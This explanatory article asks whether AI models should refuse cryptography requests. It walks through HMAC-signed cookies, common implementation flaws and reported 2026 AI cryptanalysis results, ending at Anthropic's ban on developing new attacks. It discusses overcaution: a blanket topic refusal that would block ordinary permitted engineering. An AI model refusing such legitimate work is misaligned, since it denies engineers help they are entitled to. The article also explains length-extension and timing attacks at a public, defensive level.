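# Should AI models refuse cryptography requests? Topic bans and their effect on ordinary software engineering

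## What does cryptography do in ordinary software?

Cryptography is the set of methods that keep data secret, prove who sent it, or show that nobody has altered it. Most people know it from the padlock in a browser's address bar. It also protects logins, stored passwords, payment notices between companies, phone updates and backups, so a programmer who works on any of these will eventually use it. Programmers usually call a published method from a library, supply a key and check the result, rather than inventing a method of their own. Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break such methods, is a separate field.

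In December 2026 Anthropic banned the use of its Claude AI models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, and warned that it would also block some permitted work by mistake. A broader rule, under which a model refuses any request that concerns cryptography, would affect much more everyday programming. A small, common example is the cookie that keeps a user logged in to a website.

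### A cookie with a tag

A web server handles each request separately, so after someone logs in with a password, the server needs a way to recognise later requests from the same person. NIST, the US standards agency, describes cookies as the predominant mechanism for this. A cookie is a short piece of text that the server sends to the browser, and the browser sends it back with every later request.

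Suppose the server writes the account number into the cookie, along with the time at which the login lapses:

`user=42&expires=1798761600`

The long number is midnight UTC on 1 January 2027, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. Engineers call this text the payload. The payload alone doesn't prove who the customer is, because anyone can open the browser's developer tools and change 42 to 43 to impersonate another customer.

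So the server adds a tag. It holds a secret key, a long random string that never leaves the server, and it feeds the key and the payload into a function called HMAC-SHA256:

```
payload = user=42&expires=1798761600
tag     = HMAC-SHA256(key, payload)
cookie  = user=42&expires=1798761600.7c1e09...b4
```

(This tag is invented and shortened; a real one has 64 hexadecimal digits.) When the cookie comes back, the server splits it at the dot, recomputes the tag from the payload and its own key, and compares the two tags. If they differ, it throws the cookie away and shows the login page. If they match, it checks that the cookie hasn't expired before treating the visitor as user 42.

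A tag of this kind is a message authentication code, or MAC. Normally two parties share the key, and one checks what the other sent. Here the server both creates and checks the tag, because it is protecting its own data while an untrusted client holds it.

Few engineers write cookie-signing code from scratch. Django and Flask, two popular Python web frameworks, both supply it. Flask stores session data in a signed cookie by default. Django normally stores the data in a database and sends the browser only a session ID, but it can use a signed cookie instead.

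### How HMAC makes the tag

The basic component is a hash function, which takes input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256 returns 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same digest, a one-character change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown, unpredictable input from its digest. A hash function has no key, so anyone can run it. If the server attached a bare SHA-256 digest to the cookie, a user who changed the payload could compute a new digest to match.

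HMAC mixes in the key. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997), in *HMAC*, gave the definition that software still follows:

```
HMAC(K, text) = H( (K XOR opad) || H( (K XOR ipad) || text ) )
```

H is the hash function, K the key and `text` the payload. The double bar joins two strings end to end. XOR, or exclusive-or, compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The last two ingredients are constants: `ipad` is the byte 0x36 repeated to fill one block of the hash function, and `opad` is the byte 0x5C repeated in the same way. SHA-256 works through its input in blocks of 64 bytes, so for our cookie the steps are these:

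1. Add zero bytes to the end of the key until it is 64 bytes long. (A key longer than 64 bytes goes through the hash function first.)
2. XOR the result with `ipad`, put the payload after it, and hash the whole string. This gives a 32-byte inner digest.
3. XOR the padded key with `opad`, put the inner digest after it, and hash again. The output is the tag.

The two constants turn one key into two different blocks. One test key that Krawczyk and his co-authors published is "Jefe". Its first letter, J, is the byte 0x4A, which becomes 0x7C at the start of the inner pass and 0x16 at the start of the outer pass. With that key and the message "what do ya want for nothing?", a correct program using the older hash function MD5 must produce a tag that begins 750c783e. Programmers run checks like this whenever they write or port the code.

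A key should be random and at least as long as the digest, which means at least 32 bytes for SHA-256. The formula is hardly outdated, but the US government is moving its version of the standard to a new document for clerical reasons. *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (Sönmez Turan and Brandão, 2024) is the draft. NIST considers the old format wrong for HMAC because HMAC is a scheme built from a primitive (a basic building block such as SHA-256), not a primitive itself. The old text also lacks the block sizes for a newer family of hash functions.

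### Changing 42 to 43

If the user changes the cookie to `user=43` but leaves the tag alone, the server computes the tag for the new payload, gets a value unrelated to the old tag, and rejects the cookie. Without the key, the user can do no better than guess the correct tag for account 43 from 2^256 possibilities.

Documentation for the common libraries contains live versions of this. An example in Python's *hashlib*, the reference page for the language's hash functions, signs the cookie `user-alice` and then shows the same tag failing for `user-bob`. (It uses BLAKE2, a newer hash function with a key input of its own, and a 16-byte tag, which is still far too long to guess.) Better still for our purposes, ItsDangerous' *General Concepts*, a guide to the library that signs Flask's cookies, prints a real token for the number 42:

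`NDI.MHQqszw6Wc81wOBQszCrEE_RlzY`

The part before the dot is just "42" in base64, which encodes bytes as letters and digits. Someone trying to pass as user 43 would change `NDI` to `NDM`, but the signature in the rest of the token would still be for 42, so the library would stop with a "BadSignature" error.

Anyone who has the cookie can still read the 42 without a key. A tag protects integrity by letting the server detect changes, but it does not keep the data secret. The user of a Flask site can read the session cookie but cannot modify it. Django's *How to use sessions* likewise warns about its cookie option: "The session data is signed but not encrypted". If an engineer puts a private note about a customer into that customer's signed cookie, the customer can read it.

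Encryption uses a key to make data, such as the contents of a cookie, unreadable to anyone without the right key to decrypt it. AES is the standard method. Unlike hashing, encryption is designed to be reversible. For a website, it is often simpler to keep the private data on the server and put only a random session number in the cookie.

The term "signed cookie" is loose, because the cookie carries a MAC and not a digital signature. A MAC uses the same key to create and check a tag, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. That is fine when a single server does both. It would be insecure for a phone manufacturer sending out updates, because an owner who extracted the key from one handset could forge updates for all the others. A digital signature solves this by using a private key to make signatures and a public key that can only check them.

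### What can go wrong

With a framework, all of the above takes a line or two of code. An engineer who writes it by hand, or sets up the framework carelessly, can make mistakes that ordinary testing will not catch, because a badly protected cookie still logs the legitimate user in.

The classic error is to compute `SHA-256(key + payload)` instead of using HMAC. This is insecure because SHA-256 carries a running state from block to block and returns the final state as the digest, so anyone who has the digest can resume hashing where the server stopped. An attacker with a valid cookie for account 42 can therefore compute a valid tag for a longer payload, one that ends in `&user=43` and a new expiry time, without learning the key. The longer payload must include padding bytes in the middle that depend on the key's length, which the attacker can guess in a handful of tries. If the server reads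 the last `user` field in the payload, it will treat the attacker as user 43.

This is called a length-extension attack, and it has affected real services for a long time. Rizzo (2009), in *MD5 hash extension attack breaks API authentication of Flickr and others*, reported it in the interface that other programs used to access the photo site Flickr. *Length-extension attacks are still a thing* (2025) described the same flaw in the token system of BunnyCDN, a commercial service that delivers files for websites. In the demonstration, an attacker who guessed that the secret was 16 bytes long could add `role=admin` to the end of a link to `report.pdf` and produce a token that passed the check. BunnyCDN sorts the fields of a link alphabetically, so an attacker could add only fields that come late in the alphabet. The post therefore suggested ending each link with a dummy field named `~`, which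 sorts after every letter, as a stopgap while Bunny's engineers worked on a proper fix.

MITRE's *CAPEC-461*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, recommends HMAC as the defence. HMAC's nested formula works because the attacker never sees the inner digest, which they would need to extend. Extending the outer digest produces a hash that the server would never compute. Django and ItsDangerous use HMAC, so an engineer who calls their signing functions cannot make this mistake.

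A hash function's reputation is a poor guide to whether the code using it is secure. SHA-256 is secure, but `SHA-256(key + payload)` is not a secure way to authenticate a payload. The same shortcut with BLAKE2 is safe. MD5 and SHA-1 have known collisions (pairs of different inputs with the same digest), yet ItsDangerous uses SHA-1 inside HMAC by default, and its documentation explains that HMAC does not depend on collision resistance. For HMAC with MD5, Krawczyk and colleagues estimated that the best attack then known would need tags on about 2^64 messages under a single key, or 250,000 years of traffic on a one-gigabit link. A reviewer therefore has to look at how the code uses a primitive as well as which one it uses.

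Comparing the two tags is also easy to get wrong. The obvious choice is `==`, which can stop at the first byte that differs, so a guess with a correct first byte takes very slightly longer to fail than a guess with a wrong one. An attacker who could measure that difference perfectly would find the tag byte by byte, with at most 256 tries for each of 32 bytes, or 8,192 guesses instead of 2^256. The real attack is a good deal harder because networks are noisy and each measurement needs many repeats. Still, preventing it takes no extra work. According to Python's *hmac*, the function `compare_digest` avoids this kind of early exit. In theory it can still reveal the length of a tag, but the length isn't secret. Django and ItsDangerous make the comparison safely by default.

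Frameworks can do less about a leaked key. Whoever holds the key can make a cookie for any account, and the server will accept it as valid. Source code is a bad place for the key because everyone with a copy of the repository can read it, and it remains in the project's history even if the line is later deleted. Flask's *Configuration Handling* advises generating a long random key and never committing it or pasting it into a question online. Flask can read the key from an environment variable, a value that the hosting system passes to the program at start-up. *Cryptographic practices*, from the web security non-profit OWASP, recommends storing keys in a dedicated vault. Django's default is less helpful, because the command that creates a project writes a new random key into `settings.py`, a source file, and the key stays there unless the engineer moves it.

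The damage a leaked key can do depends partly on the format of the cookie data. Django uses JSON, a plain text format, by default, and a leaked key then lets an attacker forge sessions. Some developers have preferred Python's `pickle` format because it can hold more kinds of data. But `pickle` data can also contain instructions, so the same leak lets the attacker run code on the server.

A signed cookie also needs a time limit, because without one it works until the key changes, which may never happen. The server has to enforce the limit, since a thief who has copied a cookie can keep sending it after a browser would have deleted it. This is why our payload has `expires` inside the part that the tag covers. Django's *Cryptographic signing* describes a signer that adds the time of signing to the value. The code that checks the value sets a maximum age and gets a `SignatureExpired` error for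 anything older. Flask's default limit for session cookies is 31 days.

A stolen cookie can keep working for up to thirty-one days, even after the user logs out. When the session is stored entirely in the cookie, the server has no record to cancel. A valid tag confirms that the site issued the cookie at some point, but not that it is the latest one. Sites that need logout to take effect immediately keep their sessions on the server.

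No known attack on HMAC makes regular key replacement necessary, but it limits the harm from an unnoticed leak. It can also defeat slow attacks. ItsDangerous gives the example of an attacker who needs four weeks to crack a key that the site retires after three, so the cracked key is useless. But simply swapping the key invalidates every existing cookie and logs everybody out. Django and Flask therefore accept a list of old keys, `SECRET_KEY_FALLBACKS`, which they use to check existing cookies but never to sign new ones. Django added this setting in August 2022 and Flask added it in version 3.1.

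adamj.eu's *Django* (2024), a guide to the procedure, recommends this slower route for large sites, where forcing users to log out loses business. After a known leak it would be the wrong choice, because a stolen key on the fallback list still validates the thief's forgeries. The feature had its own teething trouble as well. Zarowny, in *SECRET_KEY_FALLBACKS is not used for sessions*, reported that he had replaced his key, put the old one on the list as he understood the instructions, and apparently logged out his entire site. It was a bug in Django, which its developers fixed.

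Using the same key for different purposes can also be unsafe. Suppose a site emails one link to activate an account and another to upgrade it to a paid plan, and each contains only a user number signed with the same key. A user could paste the token from the activation link into the upgrade link. ItsDangerous and Django prevent this with a salt, a label such as "activate" or "upgrade" that the library combines with the key so that a signature made for one purpose fails for the other. The label doesn't have to be secret, so it can be written in the code.

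### Other everyday uses

The same ideas turn up in work that nobody would describe as cryptography:

- Password hashing. A site stores a digest of each password in place of the password. Plain SHA-256 is too fast for this, since a thief with the database could test guesses at enormous speed. A good password hash is deliberately slow and adds a random salt for each user; Python's documentation gives hundreds of thousands of rounds of SHA-256 as the suggested figure for 2022.
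- Login tokens and emailed links. Account recovery, time-limited downloads and ItsDangerous' example of a newsletter unsubscribe link all use a payload and a tag, like the cookie.
- TLS settings. TLS is the protocol behind the browser padlock, and it encrypts the traffic between browser and server. Engineers choose its versions and renew its certificates. NIST requires sites to mark session cookies so that browsers send them only over such connections, and Flask leaves that setting off until somebody turns it on.
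- Webhook checks. A webhook is an automatic message from one company's server to another's, such as "this customer has paid". The sender commonly attaches an HMAC tag, and the receiver recomputes it before shipping the goods.
- Software updates. The publisher adds a digital signature, and the device checks it with the public key before installing anything.
- Backups. A program encrypts the files with one key, and often encrypts that key with a second one kept somewhere else.

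## How does cryptography research differ from using cryptography?

An engineer who signs a cookie with HMAC relies on several people whose jobs have little in common. Somebody wrote the library, and somebody else checked it for mistakes. Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti designed HMAC. Other researchers have spent more than twenty years trying to break SHA-256. All of this goes under the name of cryptography, but the jobs start from different things and end in different things:

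| Work | Starts from | Produces | Skill | A typical request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a library | A product that needs protection, and the library's manual | A few lines of working code | Ordinary programming, and care with keys and settings | "Encrypt our nightly backups before they go to cloud storage." |
| Implementing a known algorithm | A published specification | Code that gives the specified output and leaks no secrets | Careful programming, and enough mathematics to follow the specification | "Write a Python checker for ML-DSA, the new US standard for digital signatures." |
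| Finding bugs | Existing code | A report of a mistake, and usually a fix | Suspicious reading, and a memory for old mistakes | "Could this function accept a signature that it should reject?" |
| Designing a primitive or protocol | A need that existing methods don't meet | A new specification, with reasons to believe it is secure | Mathematics, and a thorough knowledge of attacks | "Design a way for two hospitals to count shared patients without showing each other their lists." |
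| Cryptanalysis | A published method, with the code assumed perfect | A new or faster attack, or a record of failed attempts | Research-level mathematics | "Find a faster attack on AES cut down from ten rounds to seven." |

(A protocol is a set of steps that combines primitives to do a job, as TLS does for web connections.)

Most programmers only ever call a cryptography library. Writing one is harder, but the correct outputs are known in advance, so the people who do it can check their code against published values, such as the "Jefe" test for HMAC. Some of this code is short. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda has published an ML-DSA verifier in 350 lines of Python, though a verifier is fairly forgiving to write because it holds no secret key. Code that holds a secret key can return every correct answer and still leak the key through its timing. In *A Graduate Course in Applied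 Cryptography*, Boneh and Shoup call the field "highly brittle" because one programming error can make a secure system insecure.

Bug hunters assume the algorithm is sound and check whether a particular program follows it, while cryptanalysts look for weaknesses in the algorithm itself that would remain even if the program were flawless. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) makes the same distinction. The company's model had earlier found programmers' errors in several major cryptographic libraries, and in work published in July it found mathematical weaknesses in algorithms.

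Much cryptanalysis fails, but the failures are useful because a long list of failed attacks is the best evidence of security that anyone has for most cryptographic methods. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent.

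### Hardness assumptions

RSA is a public-key method from the 1970s. The owner of an RSA key picks two large prime numbers, keeps them private and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message to the owner, but decrypting it seems to require the primes.

Multiplying two primes is easy. With a pencil, 1,009 × 2,003 takes a minute and gives 2,021,027. Someone who sees only 2,021,027 and tries dividing it by each prime in order won't find one that works until the 169th. A computer does either job instantly at this size. But the US National Security Agency (NSA) recommends that the product used in RSA be at least 3,072 bits, about 925 digits, and nobody has published a way to factor a product that large on existing computers.

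A hardness assumption is the belief that nobody can solve a certain problem in a feasible amount of time. *Number-Theoretic Reference Problems*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*, warns that this belief is unproven. For problems like factoring, mathematicians have generally not even shown that solving them must take much longer than reading the input.

Confidence in a cryptosystem depends on the history of attempts to break it, and cryptographers read that history differently. Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), says people have studied factoring for about 350 years. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), thinks too few people have worked on any of these problems, including RSA's, to rule out better attacks. The history of factoring supports Green. Wagstaff's *Integer factorization*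 reports that the largest number anyone could factor when RSA appeared was still tiny, and that the practical use of RSA then spurred one new algorithm after another. Much of the serious work has therefore happened in the last fifty years or so, and its repeated successes are one reason RSA keys have grown.

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem, the discrete logarithm. An elliptic curve is a large set of points with a rule for adding two points to get another. The user adds up k copies of a public starting point G and publishes the result, Q. The number k is the private key. Computing Q is quick even when k has 256 bits, because repeated doubling (2G, 4G, 8G and so on) takes only a few hundred steps. An attacker has to find k from G and Q. On a well-chosen curve, the number of steps this takes with the best published general methods is roughly the square root of the number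 of points, or about 2^128 for a 256-bit curve. Factoring can be done faster, so RSA needs much longer keys for the same protection. That advantage is now in some doubt. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting that AI models have found a major weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography.

A large enough quantum computer would solve both factoring and discrete logarithms. Post-quantum cryptography, the public-key methods intended to resist such machines, mostly relies on lattice problems instead. One of these resembles school algebra, where equations such as 2x + 3y = 13 and x + 4y = 14 can be solved by elimination to give x = 2, y = 3. The cryptographic version has hundreds of unknowns and a small secret error added to every right-hand side, and its arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number, as a clock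 does at twelve. Elimination compounds the errors until they hide the answer. The possible error-free right-hand sides form a regular grid of points, called a lattice, and an attacker must find the grid point closest to the right-hand sides that contain errors.

The standard methods use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes programs more efficient (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*) but also gives attackers something to exploit. The most practical attacks ignore the pattern. Anthropic's quantum algorithms, announced in November, exploit it, but they beat older attacks only on lattices far larger than the standards use. Cryptographers call this an asymptotic result because it describes how the computation an attack needs grows with the size of the problem. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far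 short of what the attack needs at the smallest standard sizes.

Lattice methods also have a shorter history than RSA. The security writer Bruce Schneier was surprised that the NSA urged a rapid move to post-quantum algorithms, given that they are all relatively new (*NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026).

### Reduced-round attacks

Symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key, don't depend on a neat problem of this sort. AES scrambles a block of data with simple operations and repeats them until no useful pattern remains. Each repetition is called a round, and AES has 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key's length. Green thinks this deliberate messiness makes symmetric ciphers harder for AI to attack than public-key methods, whose neat structure gives a mathematician more to work with.

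Attacks on the full cipher make almost no progress, so researchers attack a version with fewer rounds. In code, this takes little more than changing the number of rounds from 10 to 7. These attacks show how much security margin the full cipher has, and may produce techniques that researchers can later extend to more rounds.

Headlines about attacks on reduced-round ciphers are easy to misread. In July 2026 Anthropic described an attack on seven-round AES that runs 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. It still takes 2^89 cipher operations, and the victim must first encrypt 2^105 inputs of the attacker's choosing under a single key, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion inputs a second. Real AES also has at least three more rounds. Even a practical reduced-round attack can do no damage. Thirteen rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, can be broken in under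 an hour on a desktop computer, but devices use all 24.

### How far a bug reaches, and how far a break

A bug in a popular cryptography library can affect many products, although people usually say that a bug affects one product and a mathematical break affects everyone. Privacy Guides' *Trail of Bits Discloses Vulnerabilities in Elliptic JavaScript Library* (2025) describes one such library, in which a flaw remained unfixed more than a year after its discovery. A reader of the site found that over 3,000 other packages depended on the library.

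The same reader also began writing an adapter that would let those packages switch to a different library, noble-curves. This could work because the bug was not in the elliptic curves themselves, so the packages could use another library that did the same calculations correctly. Repairing a bug may be slow and tedious, but it means correcting or swapping some code and replacing any leaked keys, while everyone else can keep using the algorithm.

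Correcting a program's code can't fix a mathematical break in the algorithm it uses, because a flawless program is as vulnerable as a sloppy one. Ryan reports that most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, support ML-KEM, a lattice method that two computers use to agree on a secret key, and that it also appears in OpenSSH, Signal and iMessage. These programs come from different organisations, so a coding error in one might well leave the others unaffected. No practical attack on ML-KEM itself exists, but one would affect all of them.

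They would then have to migrate to another method. Both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can drop the old one. The new method must also be developed first. In 2015 the NSA told its partners to prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms, and as SMBlog recounts, NIST released the first finished standards in 2024. Migration also can't protect traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded and can decrypt after the break. CIRG therefore recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics, and systems built so that engineers can replace one method quickly.

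Breaks vary in severity too. One attack completely broke SIKE, a candidate for the post-quantum standards, in an hour on a laptop. Anthropic published a milder attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, which reduced the number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38 for the smallest size. Doubling the key length would restore the security margin, but HAWK would lose much of the efficiency that made it attractive. Sometimes only one property of a method fails, as when MD5 lost its collision resistance but still worked inside HMAC.

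A mathematical break can even affect fewer systems than a library bug. The designers of OSGP, a protocol for smart electricity grids, used a home-made message authentication code called the OMA digest, which hardly anyone else had reason to use. Researchers recovered its key with as few as four queries and about 33 million simple operations, according to the paper quoted in Schneier's *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (2015). OSGP derived its encryption key from the same secret, so the attackers could read messages as well as forge them.

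### Designers and attackers

The OMA digest shows what tends to happen when people design cryptography without trying hard enough to break it. Anybody can "create an algorithm that he himself can't break", as Schneier writes in *Schneier's Law*, so a designer's confidence in their own algorithm is very weak evidence that it is secure. He advises asking designers what they have broken. A reader's comment under the post quotes Phil Zimmermann, the creator of the encryption program PGP, on a conversation with Brian Snow, a senior NSA cryptographer. Snow said he would never trust an algorithm from someone who had not first spent a lot of time cracking codes. When Zimmermann observed that practically nobody in commercial cryptography met that standard, Snow replied that this made the NSA's job much easier.

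*Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, an essay on Schneier's website, describes a consulting client who wanted his own encryption algorithm but considered himself a designer, not an analyst. The consultants broke his algorithm in a day and his repaired version in two days.

Professional designers invite attacks on their schemes. NIST publishes the candidates for its standards so that outsiders can look for flaws, and HAWK's designers supplied a weakened version as a challenge. Designers then use what the attacks reveal. *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* recounts that in the 1990s researchers found classes of elliptic curves on which the discrete logarithm is much easier than it should be, and that a wave of standards on how to choose curves followed. Designers also use known attacks to decide on key lengths. Purdue University's *Cryptography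 CS 555* (2021) covers factoring algorithms, discrete-logarithm attacks and NIST's recommended security parameters in the same week.

Mathematical proofs reduce the need for this testing but don't remove it. A typical proof shows that anyone who breaks the design could also solve a problem thought to be hard. But the problem may turn out to be easier than people thought, or the proof may be wrong. AI models found an error in the published proof for an encryption scheme called KINDI, according to *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*.

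### Bug hunters, students and mathematicians

A security tester who suspects that a website computes `SHA-256(key + payload)` will probably run a length-extension attack to confirm it. That attack is already public, so the only new information is that this site is vulnerable. If the tester instead finds a method with few users, such as the OMA digest, there may be no published attack to run. Proving the weakness would then require inventing one, which is cryptanalysis.

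Common terminology blurs this boundary. TechTarget includes timing attacks among the types of cryptanalysis, although many exploit a program or smart card rather than the mathematics. An engineer who replaces `==` with `compare_digest` is defending against cryptanalysis in that broad sense.

Students break ciphers as coursework. In college, Zimmermann invented what he thought was a brilliant encryption scheme, and years later he found it in introductory textbooks, where breaking it was an easy homework exercise. A modern student might program Pollard's rho, one of the factoring methods in the *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*. The program would factor small numbers but be useless against a 925-digit number. A researcher trying to improve on known methods might well start with the same program, so the student's and researcher's requests could be identical at that stage.

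Engineers who do no research also need to understand attacks after a cryptographic scheme is broken. They have to work out what the result means, find the systems it affects and compare possible replacements. Grubbs (2026) argues in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that AI models could be enormously valuable for these tasks. An engineer could do all of this without making any attack faster, but would spend much of the time asking how the attack works.

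Mathematicians can contribute to an attack without meaning to. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. OpenAI refuted it, and CIRG notes that this has already led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. Number theory is at least as closely tied to attacks. Elliptic curves, for example, protect web traffic but are also used in one of the standard methods of factoring. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, the December announcement of its ban, acknowledges that the new filters may block work in number theory, complexity theory and the design of new cryptography.

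### Which boundaries are sharp

The clearest distinction is between using or implementing a published method and searching for a new attack on it. An engineer who encrypts backups with AES does not weaken AES for anyone else. Finding bugs in code that uses standard algorithms is almost as easy to distinguish from cryptanalysis, because the bug affects one program and its users can install a fix. With home-made algorithms the difference is gradual, and the number of other systems that use the algorithm matters more than whether the work is called bug-finding or cryptanalysis.

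Cryptographic design can't usefully be separated from cryptanalysis, because competent designers spend much of their time attacking their own designs. It is also hard to predict which results in pure mathematics will help break encryption. A proof about 3-SAT, for example, can become part of an attack only after someone notices the connection.

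## What have AI developers restricted, and what prompted it?

Anthropic's rule of 8 December 2026 bans searching for new attacks on widely used cryptography but, as written, does not restrict ordinary engineering. It followed about six months in which AI models went from improving attacks on methods that no product uses to finding weaknesses in methods that protect the internet. Outside cryptographers can check the early results, which are public, but the later ones, which alarmed the US government, are secret. The public knows about those only from one short company statement and from news reports that rely mostly on unnamed sources.

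### The published results

The first results came in July. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, worked for about 60 hours on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and found an attack that makes HAWK's smallest keys much easier to recover. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* (2026), Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and later released the attack through a NIST mailing list. No product had to change, because NIST was still evaluating HAWK and nobody had adopted it.

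The same model found the faster attack on seven-round AES-128. Attacks of this kind guess some of the hidden values inside the cipher and test each possibility, and Claude found a way to eliminate one guess. Guessing a single byte takes up to 256 trials, so eliminating one guess can make the search hundreds of times shorter. The attack does not weaken the full cipher.

Anthropic also released CryptanalysisBench, a test of how well AI models do cryptographic research, which it developed with researchers from ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin. Developers can use it to see whether each new model is better at this work than the last. At the end of July, eSecurity Planet wrote that there was no evidence that AI models could break the encryption behind online banking and messaging, but that assessment was soon out of date.

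OpenAI also announced results on long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including some in cryptography. Its later refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis led to the slightly faster lattice attacks that CIRG noted.

In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) describes one as a way around older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. The NSA recommends keys at least three times as long, so the findings matter mainly to those still running old systems.

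Anthropic's lattice papers, also from November, caused more confusion than any of this, although they did not break the post-quantum standards. They appeared just as rumours were spreading that Anthropic had broken a major cryptographic method such as RSA. Tangermann compares the result to a game of telephone, with the gossip becoming much more frightening than the facts. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that nobody had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys.

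### The undisclosed weaknesses

On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography to protect national security systems. The agency referred to recent discoveries that affect cryptography already in use, but did not describe them. The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle signed a statement urging all organisations to speed up their own migration (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had received a briefing on "something" but could not yet give details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

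Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, which is still the best evidence about what happened. Researchers at the two companies, working separately and testing unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses, not coding errors, in cryptography that internet users now depend on. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies also say the weaknesses are separate from the work in Anthropic's lattice papers, and confirm that the NSA's announcement referred to these weaknesses. That confirmation supports a *Financial Times* report, summarised by Faisal, that unpublished breakthroughs had prompted the NSA's warning.

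The statement leaves out nearly everything a cryptographer would want to know, including the names of the algorithms, the resources an attack requires and how the models found one. The companies say they will not publish their methods or exact discovery dates.

The *New York Times* reported a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography on 7 December, according to Tangermann. The report concerns only a "weaker version" of the method, which could mean short keys, a special class of curves, or something else. Without the details, it is impossible to estimate how many products are vulnerable. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known since at least October and that OpenAI replicated the finding in November. "Replicated" doesn't quite fit the companies' own account of separate discoveries, although both could be true if OpenAI later found the same weakness independently, or if there is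 more than one weakness.

Accounts of the severity also differ in tone. The sources told the *Times* that the threat was more than theoretical and required no quantum computer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. These accounts are compatible, because a new method can greatly reduce the computing power an attack needs and still leave it needing too much to have been tried. Prince was telling people what to assume about RSA while the details stayed secret, so his advice is not evidence that RSA has been broken. The *Times* report names only elliptic curves.

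Based on what is public so far, engineers have no reason to replace the HMAC-SHA256 tag on a signed cookie, because it uses neither RSA nor elliptic curves. The TLS connection that carries the cookie usually does use them, so a web company that follows the NSA's advice will need to update its servers and certificates. Anthropic and OpenAI have set a deadline of the first half of 2027 for migrating their own systems, which they had expected to finish several years from now.

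### The reported pause in research

A second story circulating at the same time was that AI companies had stopped some of their own cryptographic research at the government's request. No company has confirmed this outright, and accounts vary.

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported on 30 November that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography. On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause. According to Faisal's summary, the agency also asked them to confine any further research to a small team working closely with it, which would restrict who does the work rather than halt it entirely.

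VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the affair began in the summer. He said Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration then asked the laboratories to pause, but he could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the work.

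*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, went further at about the same time. It cites two people familiar with the matter who said that all three companies had paused their research. They said Google's research nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic paused in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, treats this as confirmation. The report is good evidence, but it falls short of confirmation because it relies on two anonymous sources, and neither Google nor Anthropic answered Reuters' questions.

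Anthropic's publication of lattice papers in November is consistent with a pause that began in October, because a company can stop new research and still publish finished work.

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes claims that it asked companies to stop. In the statement Tangermann quotes, the NSA denied "slowing down advances in technology" and said it was collaborating with the laboratories on defence and on research that improves national security. That statement could be true even if the agency had asked three companies to pause one line of research for a few months.

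OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to acknowledging a pause. On a podcast released on 6 December, he said that the government had "correctly" decided that it should settle how such work proceeds and who sees the results. He did not say that OpenAI had paused anything, but the remark would be odd if the company were carrying on as before.

If the reports are right, the pause applied only to the laboratories' own researchers and did not affect engineers who used Claude or ChatGPT for tasks such as fixing a login page. Restrictions on customers came separately, first in one sentence of the joint statement of 5 December and then in a written rule at Anthropic three days later.

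### What Anthropic's rule prohibits

On 8 December, Anthropic amended its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may and may not use Claude for, and expanded the automated safeguards that block requests. The safeguards determine what users can do in practice. The announcement describes the two changes in slightly different terms.

The first prohibition is on using Claude to develop "novel or improved methods to break widely used cryptography".

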